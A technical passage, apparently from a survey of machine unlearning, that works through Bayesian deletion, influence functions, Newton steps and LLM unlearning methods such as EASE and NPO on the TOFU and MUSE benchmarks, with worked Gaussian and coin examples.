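Suppose the data are conditionally independent given θ, and θ_1 to θ_S are draws from the full posterior. To divide out the forget set, the developer gives each draw the importance weight

r_s = 1 / p(D_f | θ_s)

The average of any quantity φ(θ) under the leave-data-out posterior is then approximately

Σ_s r_s × φ(θ_s) / Σ_s r_s

and the mean weight estimates the normalizing constant C.

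Statisticians use this method for leave-one-out cross-validation, which would otherwise take a separate MCMC run for every item. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (Silva and Zanella, 2022) traces the method to a 1992 paper by Gelfand and colleagues and explains its main weakness, which is that a few draws can dominate the estimate and the variance of the weights can be infinite. This happens because the weights are largest at values of θ that fit the deleted data badly, and the full posterior rarely produces such values.

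The Gaussian model with a flat prior shows when this happens. Take n measurements with mean m and noise variance 1, and delete N_f of them, with mean m_f. Up to constants, the posterior is exp(−n(θ − m)²/2) and the weight is exp(N_f(θ − m_f)²/2). The average squared weight is then proportional to

∫ exp( −(n/2)(θ − m)² + N_f(θ − m_f)² ) dθ

For large θ, the exponent behaves like (N_f − n/2)θ², so the integral is finite only if N_f is less than n/2. At exactly half, the squared terms cancel and the integral is still infinite. The weights have finite variance only when the developer removes fewer than half the points, whatever their values, a limit that exact division doesn't have. For the coin, the weights for deleting heads from Beta(15,7) have finite variance for up to seven of the 14 heads. Beyond these limits, the estimate still approaches the right answer as the number of draws grows,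 though perhaps very slowly.

Finite variance does not guarantee a usable estimate. If we delete three of the ten measurements whose mean is 2, like the rest, the weights barely vary, and 1,000 weighted draws are about as informative as 900 unweighted ones. If the three have mean 4, the average squared weight is about 420,000 times the square of the average weight. Only about 13 of 4,000 draws would fall below the correct mean of 1.143, and these must represent half of the leave-data-out posterior.

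Models with many parameters make the problem worse. In linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior, the weights for deleting one item have finite variance only if its leverage is below 1/2. An item's leverage is how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so if there are more than half as many coefficients as items, at least one item has leverage above 1/2 and the weights for deleting it have infinite variance.

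Silva and Zanella avoid infinite variance by drawing from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, which is proportional to p(θ | D) × Σ_j 1/p(x_j | θ). To delete item x_i, they weight each draw by 1/p(x_i | θ) divided by that sum, so the weight never exceeds 1. Sampling takes about as long as fitting the original model once. A developer who expected deletion requests could prepare for them this way, but the mixture covers only single-item deletions, and larger forget sets would need their own components.

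### Pareto smoothing

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives a way to stabilize the weights and check whether the result is reliable. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, the probability that a weight exceeds a large value x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/k). The mth moment of this distribution exists only if k is below 1/m (*Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026), so the variance is finite for k below 1/2 and the mean for k below 1.

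For S draws, the method takes the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S (190 for 4,000 draws). It replaces them, in order, with the values expected in a sample of M from the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. This smoothing lowers the variance but adds some bias. An older method caps every weight at √S times the average, which biases the largest weights more.

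The estimate of k is also a diagnostic. Vehtari and colleagues found that ordinary importance sampling is very stable when k is below 1/3. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance of the raw weights is infinite, but the smoothed weights still give useful answers. Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical, and they recommend that software warn the user.

For the Gaussian model, k in the far tail is N_f/n, the fraction of the data removed, which is 0.3 for the ten measurements. If the three deleted points have mean 4, a few thousand draws do not reach the far tail. Over the range they do reach, the largest weights grow as if k were roughly 0.9, so the diagnostic would usually warn the developer, and rightly, even though 0.3 looks safe. The developer would then have to sample again using the retained data, because the diagnostic cannot supply the missing draws.

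### Influence as a covariance

Another method avoids the weights by estimating the effect of a small change in how much the forget set counts. Let a be the weight on the forget set, as in the power prior, and let ℓ_f(θ) = −log p(D_f | θ). The average of φ(θ) is then

E_a[φ] = ∫ φ(θ) × p(θ | D_r) × exp(−a × ℓ_f(θ)) dθ / ∫ p(θ | D_r) × exp(−a × ℓ_f(θ)) dθ

Differentiating with respect to a brings a factor of −ℓ_f into each integral, and the quotient rule gives

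dE_a[φ]/da = −E_a[φ × ℓ_f] + E_a[φ] × E_a[ℓ_f] = −Cov_a(φ, ℓ_f)

At a = 1, the covariance is an average over the full posterior. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, call the resulting derivative the Bayesian influence function. Deletion lowers a from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate is

E[φ | D_r] ≈ E[φ | D] + Cov(φ, ℓ_f)

If the draws with a high φ tend to fit the forget set badly, deleting it raises the average of φ.

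For the ten measurements, φ is θ itself and ℓ_f is 1.5(θ − 4)² plus a constant. The full posterior has mean 2 and variance 0.1, so the covariance of φ and ℓ_f is 1.5 × 2 × (2 − 4) × 0.1 = −0.6. The estimated mean after deletion is therefore 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, compared with an exact mean of 1.143. For the coin, deleting five heads gives an estimate of 0.610, compared with an exact mean of 0.588.

Both estimates fall short because the derivative changes during the deletion. As the three measurements lose weight, the posterior widens and moves away from them, and the covariance goes from −0.6 to −1.22. Adding up the covariance from a = 1 to a = 0 would give the exact answer, but the developer would need draws from the posteriors in between.

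The classical influence function needs no draws. It uses the trained parameters θ*, the gradient g_f of the forget set's loss there, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the total loss. Its estimate of the parameters after deletion is

θ* + H^(−1) × g_f

Kreer and colleagues show that this is the leading term of the covariance estimate when the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance H^(−1). In the example, g_f is 3 × (2 − 4) = −6 and H is 10, so the estimate is again 1.4.

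A Newton step replaces H with H_r, the curvature of the retained data's loss. Here H_r is 7, so the parameter moves by −6/7 to 1.143. The step is exact because the retained loss is quadratic, and one Newton step minimizes any quadratic loss with positive curvature.

### Finding the data to delete

A developer who wants to repair a model may first have to find out which data caused its mistakes. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, score a candidate forget set by how much its deletion would raise the log-probability of the correct answers on a set of failures. They show that this score equals

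log E[1/p(D_f | θ)] under the posterior given D and the failures − log E[1/p(D_f | θ)] under the posterior given D

The developer therefore has to update the posterior on the failures only once, rather than compute a new posterior for every candidate forget set. A first-order expansion turns the score into a sum over items. An item is suspect if its average log-likelihood falls once the model has learned the correct answers to the failures. If the failure is a single tail and the candidate forget set is the five heads from the stuck sensor, the exact score is log(22/17), or 0.258, and the first-order score is 5/22, or 0.227.

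Tanno and colleagues tested a version of this score on image classifiers trained with some labels swapped between similar classes. It found the wrong labels sooner than two established influence methods. In another test, they corrupted some images with random noise, and the score selected few of them. Removing the images it selected repaired more of the failures than removing all the corrupted ones, so the unusual images were not necessarily the harmful ones.

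To delete the chosen items, they maximize the same kind of objective as Laplace unlearning does. For the ten measurements, the first step of a simple iteration gives 1.4, which is the influence estimate. Each later step recomputes the deleted points' gradient at the new value, giving 1.22, then 1.166, and eventually 1.143. Repeated steps can therefore recover the exact answer without the retained data if the original curvature is accurate.

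### Posterior correction

Khan's posterior correction shows what gradient-based estimates leave out. Let exp(−s_i(θ)) be the factor that the prior or an item contributes to the approximation q(θ | D), so that s_i is a simple stand-in for the true loss ℓ_i, and let s_f be the forget set's stand-in. To obtain the approximation that training on D_r would give, one minimizes

−E_q[s_f(θ)] + KL(q ‖ q(θ | D)) + Σ_i E_q[ℓ_i(θ) − s_i(θ)]

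where the sum covers the prior and the retained items. The first two terms alone would subtract the forget set's stored factor. The sum corrects the remaining factors, which still depend on the old solution.

Suppose the family contains only Gaussians with variance 1. Each item's stand-in is then a straight line with the slope of its loss. If we ignore the correction, the mean moves by the full gradient of the forget set. Khan identifies this with TracIn, which traces the influence of training examples through their gradients. In the example, the mean moves by −6, from 2 to −4. This is the right direction but much too far, because straight lines don't capture the curvature of the retained points' losses.

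Expanding each retained loss to second order around the old mean supplies that curvature, and the minimizer becomes the Newton step. Khan calls this step an influence function, but the usual influence function also includes the curvature of the deleted data.

A more flexible family reduces the need for a correction. If the Gaussian's variance can change, the stand-ins include curvature. For squared losses they are then exact and the correction is zero, so subtracting the forget set's factor gives the right mean (1.143) and variance (1/7). For other losses, a developer can choose a richer family or approximate the correction.

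### How accurate the shortcuts are

The example removes 30% of the data, which makes the difference between an influence function and a Newton step easy to see. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, measured this difference for smaller deletions. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and retrained. Influence functions usually underestimated the changes from retraining, while Newton steps matched them closely. The two methods agreed when there were many more data points than parameters or when regularization was strong.

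A Newton step requires inverting a new matrix for every forget set. To save computation, the rescaled influence function adds up the Newton steps for deleting each item on its own. For logistic regression, this means dividing each item's influence estimate by 1 minus its leverage. In these experiments, this estimate was almost as accurate as a full Newton step. Influence functions tended to underestimate the effect of removing a mislabelled image that the researchers had planted, and the rescaled version estimated it better.

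Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors grow. They consider logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, n data points, d parameters and a random forget set of N_f items, where N_f and d are much smaller than √n. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

error of the Newton step ≈ N_f × d / n²

gap between the two estimates ≈ (N_f^(3/2) × d^(1/2) + N_f^(1/2) × d^(3/2)) / n²

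The ratio of the gap to the error is √(N_f/d) + √(d/N_f). If we delete one item from a model with 100 parameters, this ratio is about ten, so almost all of the influence function's error comes from using the wrong curvature. An adversary who chooses the forget set can make both methods less accurate, and if that set has many more items than the model has parameters, the bounds no longer show an advantage for the Newton step.

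Earlier bounds assumed that the loss had a minimum curvature everywhere. With the weak regularization that developers use in practice, those bounds don't shrink as the dataset grows. The new general theorem requires sufficient curvature only near the end of the Newton step, and it requires the curvature to change slowly along the step. For a convex loss, it guarantees that the step ends close to the retrained model. For a neural network, it would guarantee only that a local minimum of the retained loss is nearby, and retraining might lead to a different one.

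The 2026 paper also improves the rescaled estimate by multiplying it by n/(n − N_f), which accounts for the total amount of data removed. The doubly rescaled estimate was about as accurate as a Newton step for random deletions from a film-review dataset. The table compares the methods on the ten measurements. The extra factor works less well there because the forget set is too large a share of the data.

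| Method | Curvature it uses | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing | None | −4 |
| Influence function | All ten points | 1.4 |
| Rescaled influence function | Nine points, for each deletion separately | 1.333 |
| Doubly rescaled influence function | The same, with the change multiplied by 10/7 | 1.048 |
| Newton step | The seven retained points | 1.143 (exact) |

### Shifting every draw

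*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) presented the first unlearning algorithm for MCMC. Unlike variational unlearning, the algorithm does not need an explicit formula for the approximate posterior. It moves every existing draw by the same amount, an estimate of the deleted data's influence based on the gradient and curvature averaged over the posterior.

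For the ten measurements, every draw moves by −0.6. The new belief has mean 1.4, but its variance remains 0.1 when it should be 1/7. Deletion lowers the belief's KL divergence to the leave-data-out posterior from 2.60 to 0.26. The best possible shift would still leave a divergence of 0.028, because moving a distribution cannot widen it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove that their method's divergence exceeds that of the best shift by an amount of order N_f⁴/n³, assuming the original draws come from the exact posterior.

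They tested the method on a small Bayesian neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, deleting either 3,000 or all 5,000 training images of one class. With SGLD, the original network misclassified about 19% of the deleted images. After unlearning, the error was 31% for the smaller deletion and 74% for the larger one, compared with 47% and 100% after retraining. The method therefore removed only part of the images' influence, as in the Gaussian example. The estimated KL divergence to the retrained posterior fell by less than 1% in both cases.

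### Influence around a trained network

Kreer and colleagues apply the covariance formula to networks that developers have trained in the usual way. The classical influence function is not even defined for most of these networks, because the flat directions in their loss leave the Hessian with no inverse. Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters θ*, which gives the localized posterior

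p_γ(θ | D, θ*) ∝ exp(−ℓ(θ, D) − (γ/2) × ‖θ − θ*‖²)

The method draws samples from the distribution with SGLD, records the loss on each training and test item at every draw, and calculates the covariances of these losses. It needs no Hessian and works with any differentiable network. To first order, it agrees with the classical formula with γ as the damping.

Using θ* this way brings back the problem that the prior depends on the forget set. In the Gaussian example with γ = 10, the covariance estimate is 1.7, and even an exact deletion from the localized posterior gives 1.65. The added Gaussian stays centred on 2, a value the deleted points helped to determine. A smaller γ reduces this effect, but the draws may then move away from the trained network. Kreer and colleagues say there is not yet a rigorous way to choose γ or the loss weight. In their main image experiment, γ was 10,000 and the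 loss weight made 47,500 training images count as 200.

That experiment used a network with two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on test images. Over five repetitions, the Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, and both beat two simpler methods. The Bayesian method was slightly better than EK-FAC for small datasets and slightly worse for large ones, and took about five times as long.

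The scores varied considerably between repetitions. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the predicted changes. Estimates that were always half the correct size could get a perfect score, but a developer who used them for deletion would remove too little influence.

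The results for language models were weaker. For a 14-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method's correlation was 0.110, even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC's was 0.221, and comparing gradients without curvature gave 0.198. The researchers blame the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. On the largest Pythia models they timed, which have billions of parameters, their method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for a small set of queries. They could not check those estimates by retraining because it would have taken too much compute.

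## Language models and the predictions a retrained model would make

Large language models have billions of parameters, and very different parameter values can produce almost the same text. Nobody has a posterior over those parameters that is accurate enough for the division rule. Researchers studying unlearning in language models therefore usually compare models' predictions rather than their parameters. Let p_D(y | x) be the deployed model's probability of answer y after prompt x, and let p_R(y | x) be the probability the retrained model would give. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that predicts according to p_R, the retain-only predictive distribution. Yu and colleagues also define their target by predictions, using the average squared distance between two models' outputs on a test set.

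Matching a retrained model's predictions is easier than matching beliefs about θ. This target suits someone who objects to what a model writes, but a model can meet it while its parameters still carry the influence of the forget set.

Measuring success requires a retrained model, so researchers work with small fine-tuning datasets. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned language models on the 4,000 pairs. The forget set contains the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models can't have learned about them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only the remaining pairs therefore gives the retrained model.

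The truth ratio for a forget-set question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, and its p-value is called the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. Recent papers such as *TULIP* (2026) still use this score.

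A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the difference between the models. With two authors there are only 40 questions, and p falls below 0.05 only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least about 30 percentage points somewhere. With 20 authors, a gap of about 10 points is enough. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, but for a small forget set it is only weak evidence that the models match.

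### Refusal, uniform and suppression targets

Cong and colleagues argue that most unlearning methods for language models replace p_R with a distribution chosen by hand. A refusal target puts nearly all the probability on a reply such as "I don't know". A uniform target makes all answers equally probable. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* similarly suggests making a network as uncertain as possible about deleted items. A suppression target keeps the probability of certain answers below a small limit. For prompts about retained data, many methods simply preserve p_D, although some of the support for those answers may have come from the forget set.

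Each target is right only if the retrained model would behave that way. In the coin example, the learner predicts heads with probability 0.682 before it deletes the stuck sensor's five heads and 0.588 afterwards. A uniform target would give 0.5. The KL divergence from the correct prediction to the uniform one is 0.016, compared with 0.019 if the learner deletes nothing, so the uniform target barely helps. A learner that refused to predict in 95% of cases would have a divergence of at least 3.0.

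To suppress a model's answers, we have to choose which ones. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a sentence from the forget set, 0.3 to a paraphrase of it and 0.1 to everything else. If we remove only the original sentence and rescale the rest, the paraphrase rises to 0.75. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They unlearned 20 TOFU authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked which language one of these authors usually writes in. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English", which is the same fact in other words.

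Li and colleagues respond by also suppressing the model's own most confident answers. This blocks paraphrases, but it can also suppress answers that the retained data support, such as "English", which a model that had never seen this author might still guess.

### A lower bound on the error from suppression

Cong and colleagues prove that suppressing too much causes an unavoidable error. Let A be the set of suppressed answers, and let ρ = p_R(A | x) be the probability that the retrained model would give to that set. Suppose the unlearned model's distribution, π, gives A a probability of at most s, where s is less than ρ. Then

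TV(p_R, π) ≥ ρ − s

KL(p_R ‖ π) ≥ ρ × log(ρ/s) + (1 − ρ) × log((1 − ρ)/(1 − s))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. The probabilities that the two distributions here give to the set A differ by at least ρ − s, so TV is at least ρ − s, which proves the first inequality.

For the second, we divide the answers into two groups, those in A and those outside it. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least the divergence between the two-group distributions. This two-group divergence is the right-hand side with π(A | x) in place of s. When π(A | x) is below ρ, the two-group divergence grows as π(A | x) decreases. Since π(A | x) is at most s, the two-group divergence is smallest when π(A | x) equals s.

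Suppose the coin learner suppresses "heads" to a probability of 0.05 because every deleted record was a head. Since ρ is 0.588, the total variation distance is at least 0.538 and the KL divergence is at least 1.11, more than 50 times the divergence that results from deleting nothing. The nine heads in the retain set still support the suppressed answer, a situation that Cong and colleagues call the mixed-evidence regime.

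A developer cannot use the bound to decide which answers to spare, because ρ depends on the retrained model. The bound also doesn't cover answers outside A, so a model can satisfy it and still leak paraphrases.

### How EASE corrects a prediction

Instead of choosing a target, Cong and colleagues try to estimate how the forget set changed each answer's probability. They define the log correction

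Δ(y, x) = log p_D(y | x) − log p_R(y | x)

Subtracting Δ from log p_D recovers log p_R. For the coin, Δ is 0.148 for heads and −0.258 for tails, so the subtraction makes heads less probable and tails more probable. The difficulty is to estimate Δ without the retrained model. Their method, EASE, uses two small assistant models:

1. A sentence encoder, which turns text into vectors, finds the retained prompts most similar to the forget set. These form the near-retain set. For ten TOFU authors, it contains 40 examples.
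2. The developer makes two copies of the deployed model with some layers removed, and trains only small added matrices in each, a technique called LoRA.
3. The deletion assistant learns to predict the forget set and the near-retain set, and to give uniform predictions on other retained data.
4. The compensation assistant learns to predict only the near-retain set, and to give uniform predictions on the forget set and the other retained data.
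5. When the system writes an answer, it combines the logits of the three models. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one) before converting them into probabilities.

If z, z_del and z_comp are the logits of the deployed model and the two assistants, the corrected logits are

z_EASE = z − b_1 × z_del + b_2 × z_comp

The weights b_1 and b_2 are both 0.8 in most of the TOFU experiments. An earlier method, ULD, from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), subtracts the logits of a single assistant. The compensation assistant is meant to restore support that this subtraction takes from neighbouring retained facts. With ideal weights, adding the compensation assistant cannot worsen the approximation to Δ, because setting b_2 to zero leaves only the deletion assistant, but a developer has to choose the weights without knowing the ideal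 ones.

EASE can still move predictions towards a uniform distribution, whatever the retrained model would have predicted. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the deletion assistant has learned a forget-set answer exactly as well as the deployed model, and that the compensation assistant is uniform there, as it is trained to be. With weights of 0.8, the corrected logits are then 0.2 times the original ones, plus a constant. If the deployed model gave one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the corrected probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.29. With b_1 = 1, they would be equal.

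### The stability bound

Suppose the estimated correction for a prompt differs from Δ by a constant plus an error of at most ε for each answer. The constant has no effect, because converting logits into probabilities cancels it. The corrected distribution is therefore p_R multiplied by a factor between exp(−ε) and exp(ε), and then normalized. The normalizing constant lies in the same range, which gives

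exp(−2ε) ≤ p_EASE(y | x) / p_R(y | x) ≤ exp(2ε)

KL(p_R ‖ p_EASE) ≤ 2ε

With ε = 0.1, every probability is within about 22% of the correct one and the divergence is at most 0.2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, tightens the bound on the divergence to ε²/2, or 0.005.

These bounds apply to whole answers, but EASE corrects one token at a time. If the error is up to 0.1 at each of 50 tokens, the tighter bound sums to 0.25 over the whole answer. In the TOFU experiments, EASE corrects only the tokens that the deployed model ranks highest, so a constant shift in an assistant's logits no longer cancels, because it moves those tokens relative to the uncorrected ones. The larger limitation is that measuring ε requires the retrained model, so the bound describes what a good estimate would achieve but can't be used to check whether EASE has found one.

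### Results on TOFU

Cong and colleagues compare methods by an aggregate score that combines low memorization of the forget set with performance on other questions. For Llama-2-7B, EASE scores 0.67, 0.64 and 0.63 after unlearning 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, and the retrained models score 0.64, 0.64 and 0.63. Across this model and Llama-3.1-8B, EASE has the best score of any unlearning method in five of six settings. Three training runs of the Llama-2 experiments gave similar averages, with standard deviations of about 0.01.

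If the aim is to match the retrained model, scoring above it is not an improvement. Forget quality measures that match more directly, and EASE does not always score highest on it. For Llama-2-7B with 5% of authors removed, EASE scores 0.92 and SimNPO, a suppression method, scores 0.99.

For the same setting, Cong and colleagues also compare the distributions of log truth ratios directly. They estimate a smooth density from each model's ratios and compute the KL divergence from the retrained model's density to each unlearned model's density. The divergence is 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO. The 95% intervals for EASE (0.013 to 0.078) and ULD (0.025 to 0.132) overlap, so Cong and colleagues claim only that EASE is relatively close to retraining. The comparison also doesn't match ratios by question. Two models could have the same set of ratios on different questions and still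 have a divergence of zero, so this test is much weaker than a comparison of p_R and p_EASE for each prompt.

The results depend heavily on the near-retain set. In one series of tests, 40 examples chosen from a pool of 200 gave an aggregate score of 0.56, but the score fell to 0.23 with 20 examples and to 0.18 with 80. When the pool was enlarged to 500, the score fell to 0.22 and the model almost stopped giving correct answers about retained authors, even though the larger pool supplied closer neighbours, which ought to help the compensation assistant. Cong and colleagues describe performance as stable around their chosen settings, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A developer without a retrained model or a similar benchmark could easily choose a bad set.

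### News articles, books and mixed questions

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE*, a benchmark of longer texts with six criteria for unlearning. Three concern the people whose data the model should forget: it should not reproduce their text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern performance on retained data, large forget sets and successive requests. Only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe privacy leakage.

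One measure of leakage uses a membership inference attack, which tries to distinguish forget-set texts from texts the model never saw, usually by how well the model predicts them. The score is the percentage difference between the attack's accuracy measure on the unlearned model and on the retrained one, so zero is ideal. A negative score means that the unlearned model still predicts the forget set too well, and a positive score means that it predicts the forget set suspiciously badly. Suppressing a text too strongly can therefore reveal that it was in the training data.

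Cong and colleagues report these results for the news articles, where the text and knowledge scores measure word overlap with the correct text or answer:

| Model | Forgotten text | Forgotten knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −98.7 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 108.9 | 46.5 |
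| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

EASE nearly matches the retrained model on forgotten knowledge but reproduces less of the forgotten text. Its leakage is much lower than that of NPO (negative preference optimization) but still substantial. If the attack does no better than chance on the retrained model, a leakage score of 31 means that a forgotten article looks less familiar than an unseen one in about 66% of pairs. Gradient ascent has less leakage only because it destroyed the model.

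For this test, Cong and colleagues raised both weights to 1.3. With the weights at 0.8, the forgotten-text score is 22.7, close to the retrained model's, but the forgotten-knowledge score rises to 40.7 and leakage to 36.6. No setting they report matches the retrained model on every measure.

The book test shows a clearer case of excessive suppression. Its forget set is the Harry Potter series, and its retain set is a fan wiki about the books. The retrained model scores 30.3 on questions about the books, as expected of a model trained on the wiki. EASE scores 6.0 and SimNPO 30.1. The benchmark counts a lower score as better, but Cong and colleagues' own standard is closeness to the retrained model, and SimNPO is much closer on this measure.

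They also wrote 232 questions that each ask about one forgotten TOFU author and one retained author, to test whether a model can answer only the retained half. These tests used a Llama model with a billion parameters and the two-author forget set. Leakage, measured as word overlap with the forgotten answer, was 0.374 for the original model, 0.315 for ULD and 0.245 for EASE, which is 22% lower than ULD. The retrained model, which sets the correct level, scored 0.282, so EASE was 0.037 too low and ULD was 0.033 too high. Overlap with the retained answer was 0.246 for the retrained model, 0.249 for ULD and 0.259 for EASE. EASE leaked less and retained more, but ULD was slightly closer to the retrained model on both measures.

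In one published example, EASE misspells the forgotten author's name and invents a literary prize for him. The retrained models also invent facts about unfamiliar authors, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A system can therefore match a retrained model and still produce false statements about the person who asked for deletion.

### What is Bayesian about the correction

For an exact Bayesian learner, Δ has a meaning beyond the difference between two logarithms. If the prompt alone is not evidence about the forget set, Bayes' rule gives

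Δ(y, x) = log p(D_f | y, x, D_r) − log p(D_f | D_r)

The correction for an answer is therefore the amount by which that answer, if true, would make the forget set less surprising. In the coin example, the five deleted heads have probability 0.098 given the retained tosses. This probability rises to 0.114 if we learn that the next toss lands heads, and falls to 0.076 if it lands tails. The logarithms of the ratios of these two probabilities to the original one are 0.148 and −0.258, the corrections given earlier.

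EASE trains the assistants by gradient descent instead of calculating these probabilities. It uses uniform predictions as a training target and combines the logits with chosen weights. The fine-tuned model is a single value of θ, so p_D is not an average over a posterior. Cong and colleagues call the procedure "Bayesian-style evidence attribution". The word "style" matters because neither Bayes' rule nor sequential coherence justifies the particular correction that the assistants learn, although the procedure's target corresponds to the leave-data-out predictive distribution.

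The deployed model's weights also stay unchanged, and to run EASE, the developer has to keep a second network trained to reproduce the forget set. Cong and colleagues say they do not claim to remove information from the parameters or to certify privacy. They estimate that the assistants raise the computation for each answer to about 1.56 times the original model's.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* also leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds small networks that scale down selected neurons in the last few layers, and trains the scaling factors to approach 0 on forget-set inputs and 1 on retained ones. The training objective does not use the model's predictions, so p_R is involved only in the final test. On TOFU, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference from the retrained model. On a second benchmark, RWKU, recall under adversarial questioning is 0.052, compared with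 0.250 for the strongest competing method. Removing the added networks restores the original model, although the paper concludes that the knowledge is gone.

### Gradient ascent and the two terms of Bayesian deletion

Many methods do change the weights, and we can compare them with the evidence upper bound of Nguyen and colleagues. The bound has a forgetting term, which lowers the probability of the forget set, and a retaining term, which limits the distance from the full posterior. Gradient ascent minimizes the average log-probability of the forget-set answers, which is the forgetting term, up to scale, for a single value of θ. It has no retaining term.

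Gradient ascent nevertheless starts in the right direction. At the minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so a step uphill on the forget set is the same as a step downhill on the retain set. In the example with ten measurements, a step of size 0.1 moves the parameter from 2 to 1.4 either way. Further descent on the retain set approaches the correct value, 1.143, but further ascent on the forget set moves the parameter to 0.62, then −0.39, and to −23.6 after ten steps. Zhang and colleagues observed a similar pattern on TOFU. When they removed two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed.

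Their alternative, NPO, adapts a method for training models on human preferences and treats each forget-set answer as one to avoid. If p_θ is the changing model, the loss is

(2/β) × average of log( 1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p_D(y | x))^β )

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each answer,

W = 2 × p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_D^β)

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, the value in the MUSE experiments, it is still 0.67 when the answer is 1,000 times less probable than before, and 0.02 when the answer is 10^20 times less probable. A 50-token answer becomes that improbable when each token's probability falls to about 40% of its original value. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for a logistic regression that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number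 of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The weight slows forgetting, but it does not replace the retaining term. In Bayesian deletion, the two terms balance at the leave-data-out posterior, and the retaining term pulls back a parameter that has moved too far. The NPO loss keeps falling until the forget-set answers have zero probability, regardless of the probability the retrained model would give them. NPO also fails the inverse consistency condition of Montcho and colleagues, because it removes a different loss from the one that training added.

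Developers often add the ordinary training loss on retained data. This protects the model's other abilities, but it is not the Bayesian retaining term either. The forgetting term cancels the forget set's contribution to the full posterior. The retain-set loss already excludes that contribution, so minimizing it alone would lead to the retrained model in this example. Subtracting the forget set's loss from it with equal weight removes the same data twice, which puts the minimum for the ten measurements at −1 instead of 1.143.

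Zhang and colleagues found that some retained data helps in practice. When they used NPO to remove 20 TOFU authors, raising the weight on the retain-set loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and performance on other questions. Raising it to 5 improved performance further but lowered forget quality. They suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of a normal answer while NPO changes its facts, and that too large a weight leaves NPO with too little effect.

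## Deleted data, deleted knowledge and privacy

A model that exactly matches one retrained without the deleted data may still not do what the person who requested unlearning wanted. They may want the model to lose all knowledge of a subject, or want to stop others from finding out what the deleted records contained. They may also be unable to check what the developer did.

### Deleting records and removing a subject

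Suppose thousands of training documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, and one publisher withdraws its articles. A model retrained without them would still name Paris as the capital, so an unlearned model should too. The publisher has a claim on its articles but not on the fact. If the aim were instead to remove the fact, that answer would mean the unlearning had failed.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting data, because a forget set defines that aim completely. Deleting knowledge also requires a policy about where the subject ends. For example, someone has to decide whether a model that must forget the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Deleting data can require more than stopping the model from revealing the records. If a developer trained a model on unauthorized solutions to mathematics problems,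 deletion should also remove any general skill that the model would not have had without them.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* defines the target for the second aim as a model retrained without D_B, which is all the training data that show some concept or behaviour B. The forget set may contain only a few of these examples. A Bayesian can express this target as the posterior given all the training data except D_B, and the division rule still applies. However, D_B is hard to find. The paper cites research in which methods for deleting known examples failed badly when developers had found only some of the corrupted data. It also notes that a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many examples that no natural D_B exists.

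### Giving up information about one quantity

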